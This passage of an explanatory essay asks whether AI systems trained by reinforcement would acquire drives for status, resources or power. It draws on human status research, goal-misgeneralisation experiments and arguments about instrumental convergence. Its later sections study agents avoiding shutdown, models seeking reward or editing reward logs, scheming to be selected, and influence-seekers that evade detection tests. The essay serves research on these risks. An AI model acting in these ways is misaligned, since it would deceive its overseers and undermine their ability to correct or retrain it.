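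Some societies also depart from the average. Warriors among the Yanomamö of the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but warriors among the Waorani, who live in a similar way, did not. In monogamous societies, the link between status and surviving children was about a third weaker. The data suggest that higher status usually goes with more surviving children, but not to the same degree in every society.

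The studies also cover only men, and most used height, strength, hunting skill or wealth as stand-ins for status, which leaves some doubt about what they measured. A strong, healthy man might be respected but have more children because of his health. *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons* raises the same problem for animals, since good physical condition could lead to both high rank and a long life.

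Later work suggests the pattern is less uniform. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* describes the link between hunting success and reproduction as less clear in very egalitarian groups. Among the Batek of Malaysia, foraging returns and willingness to share were both weak predictors of lifetime reproductive success. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that many studies have found no relationship or a negative one between status and fertility, especially in market-dependent populations. Those populations are recent, so they are better evidence of the drive's current effects than of how it evolved.

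In *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, Ross et al. (2023) compared how unevenly children are distributed among adults in 90 human societies. This inequality varied little between foragers, herders and farmers. Ross et al. suggest that social norms favouring monogamy hold it down where differences in wealth would otherwise raise it. A stable outcome can therefore come from two changing influences that offset each other, rather than from a constant one, much as grass and fences together gave a stable sign of a cow.

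### Foragers who keep each other equal

Some societies punish people who try to get ahead. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, analysed 666 passages of ethnography about four African forager groups: the Hadza, the San, the Mbuti and the Okiek. In all four, people leave camps with domineering members, and leaders can advise but not command. The Hadza, San and Mbuti also share meat widely and mock anyone who boasts. Some San use their word for "chief" as a joke, and a successful San hunter may stop hunting for a while so that others can get attention.

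The Okiek are less egalitarian. Their lineages own rights to certain products of the land, and sons inherit beehives and livestock. When some San settled in one place, leaders and differences in wealth emerged too. This happened much too quickly for genetic change, so people's genes must allow very different social arrangements.

These groups may not be typical of the human past. Thomson and colleagues first searched worldwide and found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. They chose African groups partly because those groups are known for being egalitarian. Critics of the traditional picture point out that modern foragers often live on poor land and deal with farmers, while some ancient foragers had permanent settlements and social ranks.

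The anthropologist Christopher Boehm interprets levelling as evidence that the desire to dominate is universal. If nobody wanted to be in charge, there would be little need for the ridicule, ostracism and occasional execution that an *American Scientist* review of his book describes. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) similarly argue in *Egalitarianism is not Equality* that self-interest, including concern for one's own status, helps keep these societies equal. They find that even societies known for equality are often unequal in areas such as leadership, social connections and reproduction.

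An experiment with the Hadza supports this view. As Eurasia Review reports in *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*, researchers gave 117 adults either more or less food than an unnamed campmate and let them change the division in private. Only 40.9% of those with more gave any away. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* that the Hadza mainly dislike inequality when they themselves have less. Much of their daily sharing may depend on others asking for a share.

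But levelling also changes what ambition achieves. If bullying wins food and mates in one group and leads to exile in another, dominance does not consistently lead to success. A species with that history should not evolve a simple drive to dominate. It might evolve a drive for respect, if respect was useful in both groups, or an ability to tell what others in the group will tolerate.

Anderson and colleagues report that the desire for respect appears across cultures, sexes and personalities, while the desire for power varies a lot between individuals, and some people actively avoid power. One of their explanations is that others band together to remove the powerful, which makes power a less reliable source of rewards. They don't test it, and it doesn't fit every society. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, dominance and prestige are both associated with higher fertility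 in marriage among Tsimane men in Bolivia, although only prestige is associated with lower child mortality.

### Hierarchies without a contest

Prestige is the kind of status that people give freely to someone with skill or knowledge. It can produce a steep hierarchy even if nobody is trying to climb it. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) show this in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, using a model in which individuals repeatedly choose whom to copy. Leaving aside the distance between individuals, person *j* attracts a weight of

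(1 + P*ⱼ*)*ˢ*

where P*ⱼ* is the prestige that *j* has built up from being copied before, and *s* is how strongly people respond to prestige. If *s* is 1, someone with a prestige of 3 gets twice the weight of someone with a prestige of 1. If *s* is higher, early popularity snowballs.

To measure *s*, Morgan and colleagues put 800 people into groups of ten for an online task. Participants judged whether blue or yellow dots were more common, then saw how accurate each group member had recently been and how often others had copied them, and chose one to copy. The researchers estimated *s* at 2.76. At that value, the person with a prestige of 3 gets 6.8 times the weight instead of twice. A few people in each group ended up with much of the influence.

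Participants earned money for being accurate and for copying accurate people, but not for being copied, so the hierarchy came from followers looking for good information. A similar sensitivity to prestige was also useful in an evolutionary simulation. These findings suggest where the benefits of prestige came from, though they don't explain why people want it. If help and knowledge were valuable in every habitat, people who could provide them would have benefited from being known for it.

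On this view, the constant feature of human life that produced the desire for status may have been cooperation as much as competition. People still compete to be the most admired hunter or healer, but they do it by being useful. The argument about AI usually assumes that a learner would pick up the urge to take a larger share, which is closer to dominance than to earning admiration.

### What other species can show

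Humans live in groups and also occupy a huge range of habitats, so both explanations predict that they should have status drives. Other combinations would separate the two:

| | Narrow habitat | Wide range of habitats |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary species | Neither explanation predicts a status drive | Only variety predicts one |
| Group-living species | Only social structure predicts one | Both predict one |

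Leopards belong in the top right, since adults live mostly alone in places as different as rainforest and semi-desert. They have no obvious status drive, but this is a poor test because a solitary animal has no group in which to hold a rank. They also compete with each other, fighting over territory and mates. A fairer test would put solitary animals in groups and see whether those from varied habitats try to outrank each other more than those from uniform habitats do.

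Naked mole-rats fit the explanation that status drives come from constant social competition. They live in underground colonies, where conditions vary little, and *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes fights between females. The same work reports that high-ranking female baboons eat up to 30% more food than low-ranking ones, and that high-ranking hyenas of both sexes get more time at carcasses.

Broader comparisons also support social structure as an explanation, at least among animals that live in groups. Shivani et al., in *Dominance rank and female reproductive success*, combined studies of female social mammals and found that high rank consistently brings reproductive benefits. The size of these benefits seemed to depend more on competition within the group over breeding and social position than on ecological competition. Shivani et al. warn that the true effects may be smaller, partly because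 journals may have published positive results more readily.

But group living does not determine how steep a hierarchy is. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* contrasts rhesus and Japanese macaques, which have strict hierarchies, with Tonkean and moor macaques, which are much more tolerant. Habitat could be part of the reason, since rhesus macaques live across much of Asia, while Tonkean and moor macaques live only on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. But these species differ in many other ways, and four species are too few to separate the causes.

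High rank can be valuable without producing a drive to compete for it. *Whither dominance?* notes that male chimpanzees compete for status while females start low and rise in a queue. If outliving others is enough to move up, an animal can benefit from high rank while doing little to pursue it. Studies that relate rank to offspring can't be used to distinguish animals that compete for rank from those that wait for it.

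### Wanting resources without rivals

A desire for resources could have a simpler origin than a desire for status. An animal that lives alone and faces a hard winter does better with a store of food, even if no other animal tries to take it. Scarcity alone could therefore produce a drive to acquire things. Evidence about whether rivals were present doesn't settle whether people or AI systems would develop such a drive.

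But for mobile foragers, accumulating possessions was often a bad strategy. People who move every few weeks can keep only what they can carry, and meat soon rots. According to Thomson and colleagues, sharing protected foragers against bad luck in hunting, since those who gave food away could expect some back when they had none. Some San groups also maintain networks of gift exchange, in which being wealthy means having more partners than usual. Owning a lot, unlike having access to food in hard times, was not useful everywhere.

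The Okiek saved honey and cattle, and this wealth helped them through shortages. A learner that experienced both saving wealth and relying on generous neighbours would do best to represent what they have in common, security against future need, and to work out locally which one provides it.

Status can also bring benefits without resources. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka, central African foragers who accumulate few possessions, men who received more gifts in gift games were more likely to have several wives. Respect and wealth often go together in richer societies, but a drive for one isn't evidence of a drive for the other.

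### An inherited reward for approval

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies ideas about the brain to AI safety, proposes that evolution supplies only the beginning of the status drive. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes inborn reward signals in the brain that guide learning. For example, pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. Another signal, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, makes it feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. It is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other.

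The signal then generalises to situations where the other person is absent, so people feel proud or ashamed when they imagine what a friend or hero would think of them. They also learn what earns approval in their own society, so the same signal can lead one person to practise hunting and another the violin. Someone saving for a car gives up other pleasures for months, but telling friends about the plan, or imagining their admiration, feels good straight away.

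This resembles the fly experiments, in which evolution fixed the kind of evidence the flies learned from, and experience determined what they chose. The inherited part can stay simple because other people's reactions were a useful guide in every society, whatever those people admired. Byrnes hypothesizes that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, are responsible, but the details remain unknown.

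Approval Reward isn't a drive to beat others, since a person among contented friends could get plenty of approval without outranking anyone. So it doesn't directly explain why participants in the experiment preferred to be the only one with high status. Perhaps attention and admiration are scarce enough that people seeking approval have to compete for it.

Byrnes also thinks the same signal makes people follow social norms, even when nobody is watching. An AI trained by reinforcement would not have this signal unless programmers built it in, and Byrnes expects powerful agents without it to be ruthless. Secretly rewarding a robot for following rules, for example, would probably teach it to want to be seen following them. Language models are a partial exception, since they learn from human writing and already show some approval-seeking behaviour. Byrnes takes no position on whether that behaviour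 would last in more capable models.

### Did evolution instil a goal of status?

People who study AI risk disagree about how much the human status drive should reassure them. Some see it as a success for evolution, because people make decades-long plans to gain prestige in professions their ancestors could not have imagined. By contrast, a man may find a woman just as attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests sexual attraction depends more on specific cues.

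Critics reply that this argument identifies the goal only after seeing the result. Nobody set out to make people want status, so the fact that they do is no evidence that a designer could instil a chosen goal. Critics also object that almost any behaviour can be called status-seeking. If a man works late, he wants a promotion, and if he goes out with friends, he wants to be popular. Defenders answer that the concept can still be used to make predictions, because most of the things a person could do with an evening would not raise their status at all.

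People also disagree about whether status is a single goal. A teenager might want to sit with the popular students at lunch and also dream of becoming a film star. An observer would call both status-seeking, but the teenager's brain need not contain any concept that connects them. An inborn reward for being liked could make each plan attractive separately. Defenders of the single-goal view think that because people consistently seek prestige in very different forms, the evidence suggests a shared concept.

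Modern life may make the status drive look more adaptable than it is. People gave schools, armies and companies ranks, titles and ceremonies because these motivate people who care about status. If institutions fit the drive, its success in modern societies is weaker evidence of how well it would work in an environment that nobody had adapted to it.

### One species

Comparing the 33 societies can show whether status goes with having more children in different environments. But the societies are not independent tests of what produced the status drive, because their people share most of their evolutionary history. Dunlap and Stephens could breed separate populations of flies under different conditions and compare what evolved. A similar comparison in humans would need a second lineage whose members lived alone in varied habitats, or in groups that never left one valley, and no such lineage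 exists.

The human case shows that a learner shaped by natural selection can end up pursuing social standing in settings its ancestors never encountered. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or which of the many things those ancestors had in common caused it.

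## How agents acquire goals from what stayed constant in training

Researchers can train an artificial agent, change a feature that had stayed constant, and train another, whereas they can't rerun human evolution without rivals. Most of these experiments use small networks in simple games, but they give direct evidence about which goals an agent learns from a constant feature and how much that feature must vary to change the result.

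A misleading feature leads an image classifier to give a wrong label, but an agent can learn to pursue such a feature as a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skill and get stuck, or it may keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. The second failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can do more damage because the agent is still capable of achieving that goal.

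### Several goals can fit the same rewards

Suppose a game rewards an agent for touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Touch the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" then call for the same moves and earn the same reward. The same is true of "touch the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise jump into the lava", because the coin is never anywhere else in training.

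Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the collection of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. They represent a goal as a reward function θ, which assigns a number to every state the game can be in. θ belongs to the set if

for every state *s* visited in training, the trained agent's action in *s* has the highest expected total reward under θ

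Training places almost no limits on the values a goal assigns to states that never came up. Extra training levels rule out an unintended goal only if at least one of them calls for a different action under that goal than under the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing" for such levels, and these are the relevant variation to add when training an agent.

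### A coin that never moved

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training. When they later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

A program generates a new layout for each training level. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), agents trained on 100,000 levels and still learned to go right, because going right worked in every layout. The standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidents.

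Langosco and colleagues then tested relevant variation directly by training more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and higher percentages helped more.

It is a little surprising that so few levels were enough. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin about half the time, it loses only about 1% of its reward when the coin is randomly placed in 2% of levels. In the cow and camel example with ten countries, the background had to be misleading in two of them before following shape became the better strategy. But shape was often wrong there too, whereas touching the coin always earns the reward, so running right does worse than going for the coin every time it fails.

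A little variation in an object's location during training isn't always enough to stop agents from using location as a guide. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. CoinRun agents seem to need less variation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

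It is also hard to say exactly what the first CoinRun agent had learned. These agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin usually was. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

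Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, or has lost the skill itself. They compare how well its path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was above 99.9% when it went to where the goal used to be. It was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The comparison uses only behaviour, so it doesn't show that a network represents a goal. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

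### Keys that stopped being useful

The second game is more relevant to the argument about resources. An agent explores a maze containing keys and chests, and each key opens one chest. The agent gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed the ones it already had.

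Keys were scarce in training, so each additional key had the same value: it let the agent open one more chest. The agent never had enough keys to open every chest. With ten keys and three chests, only the first three keys are useful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were also easier to learn about than chests, because an agent that values keys gets feedback more often.

This experiment is probably the clearest demonstration that an agent can keep pursuing a resource that was only ever a means to an end. The maze contained no rival, so scarcity alone produced the behaviour. However, the agent didn't ignore chests, and the experiment doesn't show that it would have sought other kinds of resources.

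### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train large models in several stages with different aims, and an agent may carry a goal from one stage into the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, earned a reward and ended the game. Twelve of the agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second.

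Afterwards Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

Training did not specify how agents should choose between two objects, yet their choices were orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In the remaining pairs, the agent preferred the object with the higher score 89.73% of the time.

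Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. This does not hold for all agents. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained on yellow diagonal lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The most salient feature probably depends on the network and on how the game draws its objects.

Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. A feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable and limited how much value the second stage's new features gained. Agents trained on more distinct features later pursued more kinds of objects.

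Brown and Young explain these effects with a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training on a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each feature has a value, and an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its features. When there is only one object in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability

*eᵛ* / (1 + *eᵛ*)

Training on an object changes the values of its features until *v* reaches a fixed target. Suppose that the target is 2, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross:

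| | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 1 because of its shape. Training has to add only 1 more, which it divides equally between "black" and "cross". If the agent had trained only on the black cross, "black" would have reached 1 instead of 0.5. Given a red ring and a black ring, this agent would tend to choose the red one, although its latest training rewarded black.

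The full method also lets some features change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. Its predicted values correlated at 0.79 with the scores from the agents' actual choices. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example might suggest. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and used one type of network and one type of maze.

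In the example, the shape that stayed constant through both stages ended up with the highest value. But "red" kept its value too, because the second stage contained no red objects. In the simple version of the model, the value of "red" falls only if later mazes contain red objects that earn nothing. If large AI systems behave similarly, leaving competition out of the final stage of training might not remove a tendency to compete that the system had learned earlier. To remove it, developers would have to include opportunities to compete that bring no reward.

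### Why a goal might reach beyond its training

The new mazes were about the same size as the old ones, but concern about AI mostly involves what Ngo and colleagues call broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unprecedented situations. A system could acquire such goals without training at that scale.

Ngo and colleagues observe that modern networks increasingly handle situations unlike those in their training. They think networks do this by learning general concepts. If a network also represents its goals in terms of these concepts, then its goals should apply as widely as the concepts do. Their main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

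A goal without restrictions may be simpler to represent than one with restrictions. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and training tends to favour simplicity. The key-collecting agent fits this pattern, since "collect keys" is simpler than "collect keys while there are still chests to open". Developers might also train systems directly on long tasks, such as running a large organisation.

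These reasons to expect broad goals apply to good goals as much as to bad ones. InstructGPT, for example, extended roughly the goal its developers intended. The argument also assumes that networks plan towards goals they represent internally. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks do this, but expect it to become much more common.

If a network learns the wrong goal, greater skill won't necessarily help. An agent might use one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but they also make it more effective at getting the wrong results if the scores are wrong.

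### Rewarded in training, or useful for almost anything

In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo proposes a version of instrumental convergence for training, in which many different training environments would lead agents to pursue widely useful goals such as survival and resources. Ngo suggests that this could happen in two ways.

Training can reward gathering resources until the agent wants them for their own sake, even if it doesn't understand why they are useful. Alternatively, an agent may want something else and work out that resources would help achieve it.

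An agent can learn to want something for its own sake only if it had the opportunity to pursue it during training. In Ngo's example, an agent that can't improve itself during training won't learn to want self-improvement for its own sake, but it may later realise that improving itself would help with its other goals.

Training also changes a network in small steps, so it mostly finds behaviour the agent could stumble upon. It is unlikely to instil a desire to tamper directly with the reward mechanism, because an agent would rarely do this by accident. But an agent that already wanted a high score might think of doing so.

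The argument that learners absorb whatever stays constant in training applies only to goals that training rewarded. Adding tasks in which extra resources bring no reward could weaken a learned goal of acquiring resources. It would have much less effect on an agent that works out for itself that resources are useful, since an agent can understand that money is useful without ever being rewarded for making any.

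Ngo predicts that agents trained in sufficiently rich environments on difficult objectives will want resources, knowledge and power for their own sake. The keys-and-chests experiment makes this plausible for one simple resource, but it is weak evidence about power, which takes many forms and usually involves other people.

### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar try to predict power-seeking without knowing which goal an agent learned. They start from a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about the best policies for many reward functions. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the best policy for most reward functions tends to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is shut down stays shut down and loses every other option.

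But training doesn't choose from all possible reward functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider only those in the training-compatible set, and ask what an agent would do in a new situation where it could choose whether to shut down.

Suppose that the agent values a reward one step later at 80% of an immediate one. Under one compatible goal, shutting down brings a single reward of 8, while staying in a certain room brings a reward of 1 at every step. The room is worth

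1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5

so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 40 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent stays on. The new goal fits the training record equally well, because neither the room nor the shutdown state came up in training.

If there are five such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has five counterparts that favour staying on. If all compatible goals are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in six, and more rooms lower that limit.

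The proof depends on several assumptions, of which these matter most:

- The agent has learned a goal that works like a reward function.
- It is equally likely to have learned any goal in the training-compatible set.
- From the new situation, it can't reach any state that it visited in training.
- It cares enough about future rewards.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the second assumption. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because experience with other people's property carries over. Having several other options, such as using the snake to scare children, doesn't make them much less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that modern networks also learn general features, so an AI system that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

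Ngo makes a similar point about counting arguments in the comments on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most possible ways to put a car together leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer little from this about the cars people build.

The experiments support this objection. CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right when the coin moved. If all compatible goals were equally likely, the agents would have behaved in many different ways, since very few of those goals favour running to the end. Brown and Young could also predict how agents would respond to new objects from the features those objects shared with earlier goals.

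Thorstad's snake example is less reassuring than it seems, because it assumes that the agent learned the right rule, whereas the CoinRun agent reliably carried over the wrong one. Rejecting the assumption of equal likelihood makes the constant features of training more important, because they help determine which goal the agent carries over.

Krakovna and Kramar's defenders can reply that the argument needs only a general tendency, not a prediction of the exact goal, because resources and continued operation would help with most goals an agent might plausibly learn from its rewards. This may be true, but it is a separate claim that the proof doesn't establish. Thorstad adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that their shutdown situations are common or that avoiding shutdown in them would be catastrophic. An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to take control of anything else.

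A more basic objection from critics is that a reward function is not a goal. Reward shapes the network during training, but afterward the network may contain nothing that resembles a reward function, and it may respond to several things at once. For example, networks trained on mazes with cheese near the top right corner sometimes head for the corner and sometimes for the cheese, depending partly on the distances. The mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun is another reason to doubt that such an agent has a single goal.

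Defenders answer that a reward function can usefully describe a network's behaviour even if the network doesn't contain one, just as physicists can calculate a ball's momentum although the ball doesn't store that number. Critics reply that almost any behaviour maximises some reward function invented afterwards. To be useful, the description has to predict what the agent will do in untested situations, and in these games, predictions that treated every compatible goal as equally likely were poor.

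## What stays constant when language models are trained on many tasks

Researchers who trained agents on CoinRun put the coin at the end of every level, so they knew which feature stayed constant. A large language model trains on thousands of unrelated tasks, such as repairing a program, summarising a contract or answering a medical question. It is much less obvious what these tasks have in common.

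Developers build such models in two main stages. During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning (RL) then gives it tasks to attempt, and strengthens whatever led to a high score from the grader. Nearly all of the RL tasks share four things, and a model could come to pursue any of them:

| What the tasks share | What a model could learn to pursue | When this could go wrong |
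|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Doing what the instruction asks | The instruction is harmful or badly worded |
| A grader | A high score | The grader makes a mistake, or nobody is grading |
| The character of a helpful assistant | Acting as that character would | The character has flaws that training didn't expose |
| Reinforcement of whatever scored well | Keeping its influence over what the model does later | Developers want to retrain or replace the model |

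Following the instruction usually earns a high score, but graders make mistakes. Satisfying the grader always earns a high score, because the grader's judgement determines the score. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb therefore predicts that a policy will learn to satisfy the grader. But ease of learning also matters, and a network trained on a great deal of human writing may learn about instructions more easily than about graders.

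### Following instructions or pleasing whoever gave them

In their exchange about influence-seeking, Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about what models learn from training on many tasks. Ngo expected models to learn a general motivation to follow instructions. A goal tied to one task doesn't extend well to longer periods, since reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years. But many tasks come with instructions, and Ngo thought that simulated tasks and pretraining would provide enough examples for models to learn the concept "follow instructions". A model could then take on a ten-year project because someone asked it to, without pursuing whatever is easiest to measure.

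Christiano replied that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" is a very natural version of following instructions. Neither goal is more familiar than the other on a ten-year task, so Ngo's point about long tasks doesn't favour either. Christiano thought a model would quite likely score significantly worse if it followed instructions without regard to how training evaluates it. The rating a person would give if asked also seemed to him a better-defined target than the spirit of an instruction.

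Suppose that in 2% of tasks the grader scores a confident false answer higher than an honest "I don't know", although the instruction asks for honesty. On those tasks, a model that follows the instruction earns less reward than one that aims for high ratings. The grader's mistakes make the two goals earn different rewards, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun, except that here the wrong goal earns more. A perfect grader would remove the incentive to learn the wrong goal, but both goals would then earn the same reward in every task, so training scores couldn't show which one the model had learned.

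Ngo also distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use for training from the more laborious checks they can use to judge a finished model. A model that has learned to do well on the training feedback has had no training in gaming the later checks, so they may reveal the problem. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the feedback and the checks, because developers design their training to produce models that pass the checks.

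Christiano imagined models generalising towards the evaluation process itself. Such a model could care about the rating, the record of it in a dataset or the sensors that supply the data. In the extreme, he thought, caring about these things leads to influence-seeking, presumably because controlling the process is the surest way to get the desired result. But he considered it an open empirical question how models would generalise.

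### Judging motivations by what they cause

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers a general way to compare these possibilities. It treats a network's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. One pattern in a robot might be "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". A motivation, in this purely behavioural sense, is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome.

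Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another network. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate motivation, such as passing the tests that are correct.
2. Work out what the agent would do if it had that motivation.
3. Trace the consequences, to see how much these actions increase the motivation's influence on the model that developers finally deploy.
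4. Adjust for how likely the network was to develop the motivation in the first place.

If one of ten tests contains an error, an agent that cares only about passing correct tests may pass just the other nine. An agent that cares about reward passes all ten and also writes the kind of code that the scoring network scores highly, so training strengthens the motivation to get reward more.

Whether training reinforces a motivation can depend on what the agent can do. An agent that wants a high number in the log file where its rewards are stored will normally try to earn more reward. But if it can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, it may do that instead, and training will not reinforce the motivation.

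Three kinds of motivation could lead to the highest possible score:

- **Fitness-seeking:** the model wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
- **Scheming:** the model has some other long-term aim and tries to be selected so that it can pursue that aim later.
- **A kludge:** the model has many narrow motivations, such as passing tests in one task and flattering the user in another, which together earn a high score.

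These motivations lead to the same behaviour in training but could have very different results afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of a model that cheats on tests. If it cheats to get reward, a more capable version might find new ways to get it, including manipulating people. If it cheats because of a kludge that suited the training tasks, it is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike any it has used before.

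Training on varied tasks works against both simple habits and a kludge of narrow motivations, because a general motivation helps with a new task as long as the model can work out what will score well. But the tasks have to vary in what earns reward. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, one narrow motivation for each may be enough to cover thousands of tasks.

The fourth step can outweigh the others. Many current models probably finish RL without learning cheats that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. Developers can also strengthen the intended motivation through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit a loophole. Exploiting it then no longer conflicts with following instructions.

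### Reward is only one possible target

Redwood Research argues that people who worry about reward-seeking should worry about other forms of fitness-seeking too. Reward-seeking is a plausible result of training because a single simple goal covers every task. The same is true of a goal of being deployed, since a model with that goal also has a reason to score well.

Another possible target is the return on a single action, which is the total of the rewards that follow it:

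G*ₜ* = r*ₜ* + γr*ₜ*₊₁ + γ²r*ₜ*₊₂ + …

Here r*ₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. If γ is 1, the return on every action then equals that reward, so a model that cares about the return on each action behaves just like one that cares about the task's reward. Their goals still differ, and an agent that cares only about its current action might find it harder to carry out a long plan to take control.

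A schemer has to reason that scoring well will help with its long-term aim, and be ready to stop trying to score well if that changes. Training may never require that readiness to stop, so it could disappear, leaving a model that pursues being selected for its own sake.

An "honest test" could reveal some of these goals. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own reward inside a sealed-off copy of the training system. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. But models may not believe the offer, especially if developers have trained against such tests before.

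Redwood Research worries that developers who keep retraining models that fail such tests could end up with influence-seekers, which are harder to detect. This could happen even if none of the original tasks rewarded gaining influence, because the pressure would come from how developers choose which model to release. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

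### Why more tasks could favour reward-seeking

A model can get high rewards without ever thinking about reward. It could, at the extreme, memorise a good answer to every training task. A simple mathematical model suggests when reasoning about the grader should spread anyway. The average reward on a task is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

where *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about what the grader will reward, *s* is the average reward on those attempts, and *l* is the average reward on the others.

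Training increases *p* as long as *s* is higher than *l*. But if *p* is small, the model spends most of its attempts practising ordinary methods, which raises *l*. Once *l* reaches *s*, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage and may stay rare.

More tasks can change this if reasoning about graders carries over between tasks and ordinary skills don't. Suppose that ordinary skill takes 100 training steps per task to catch up, and that each of these steps multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.01 in every task. The share of attempts that involve reward-seeking then ends up as follows:

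| Number of tasks | If it starts at 1% | If it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 59% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 68% |

In the full model the advantage shrinks gradually, but simulations with up to 10,000 tasks gave a similar result. Reward-seeking increased with the number of tasks, though the increase took more tasks when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. These results assume that reward-seeking raises scores on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

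So adding tasks to prevent narrow habits could strengthen a tendency that works in all of them. The same equations could describe influence-seeking, if that helped in enough tasks. But harmless abilities that carry over between tasks, such as arithmetic, also grow stronger under these equations. If careful reading and general problem-solving improve quickly across tasks, thinking about the grader may never gain much of an advantage. The equations assume that each attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that the benefits from different tasks simply add up. Experiments on real language models would have to test both assumptions.

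### Changing what a model believes about its grader

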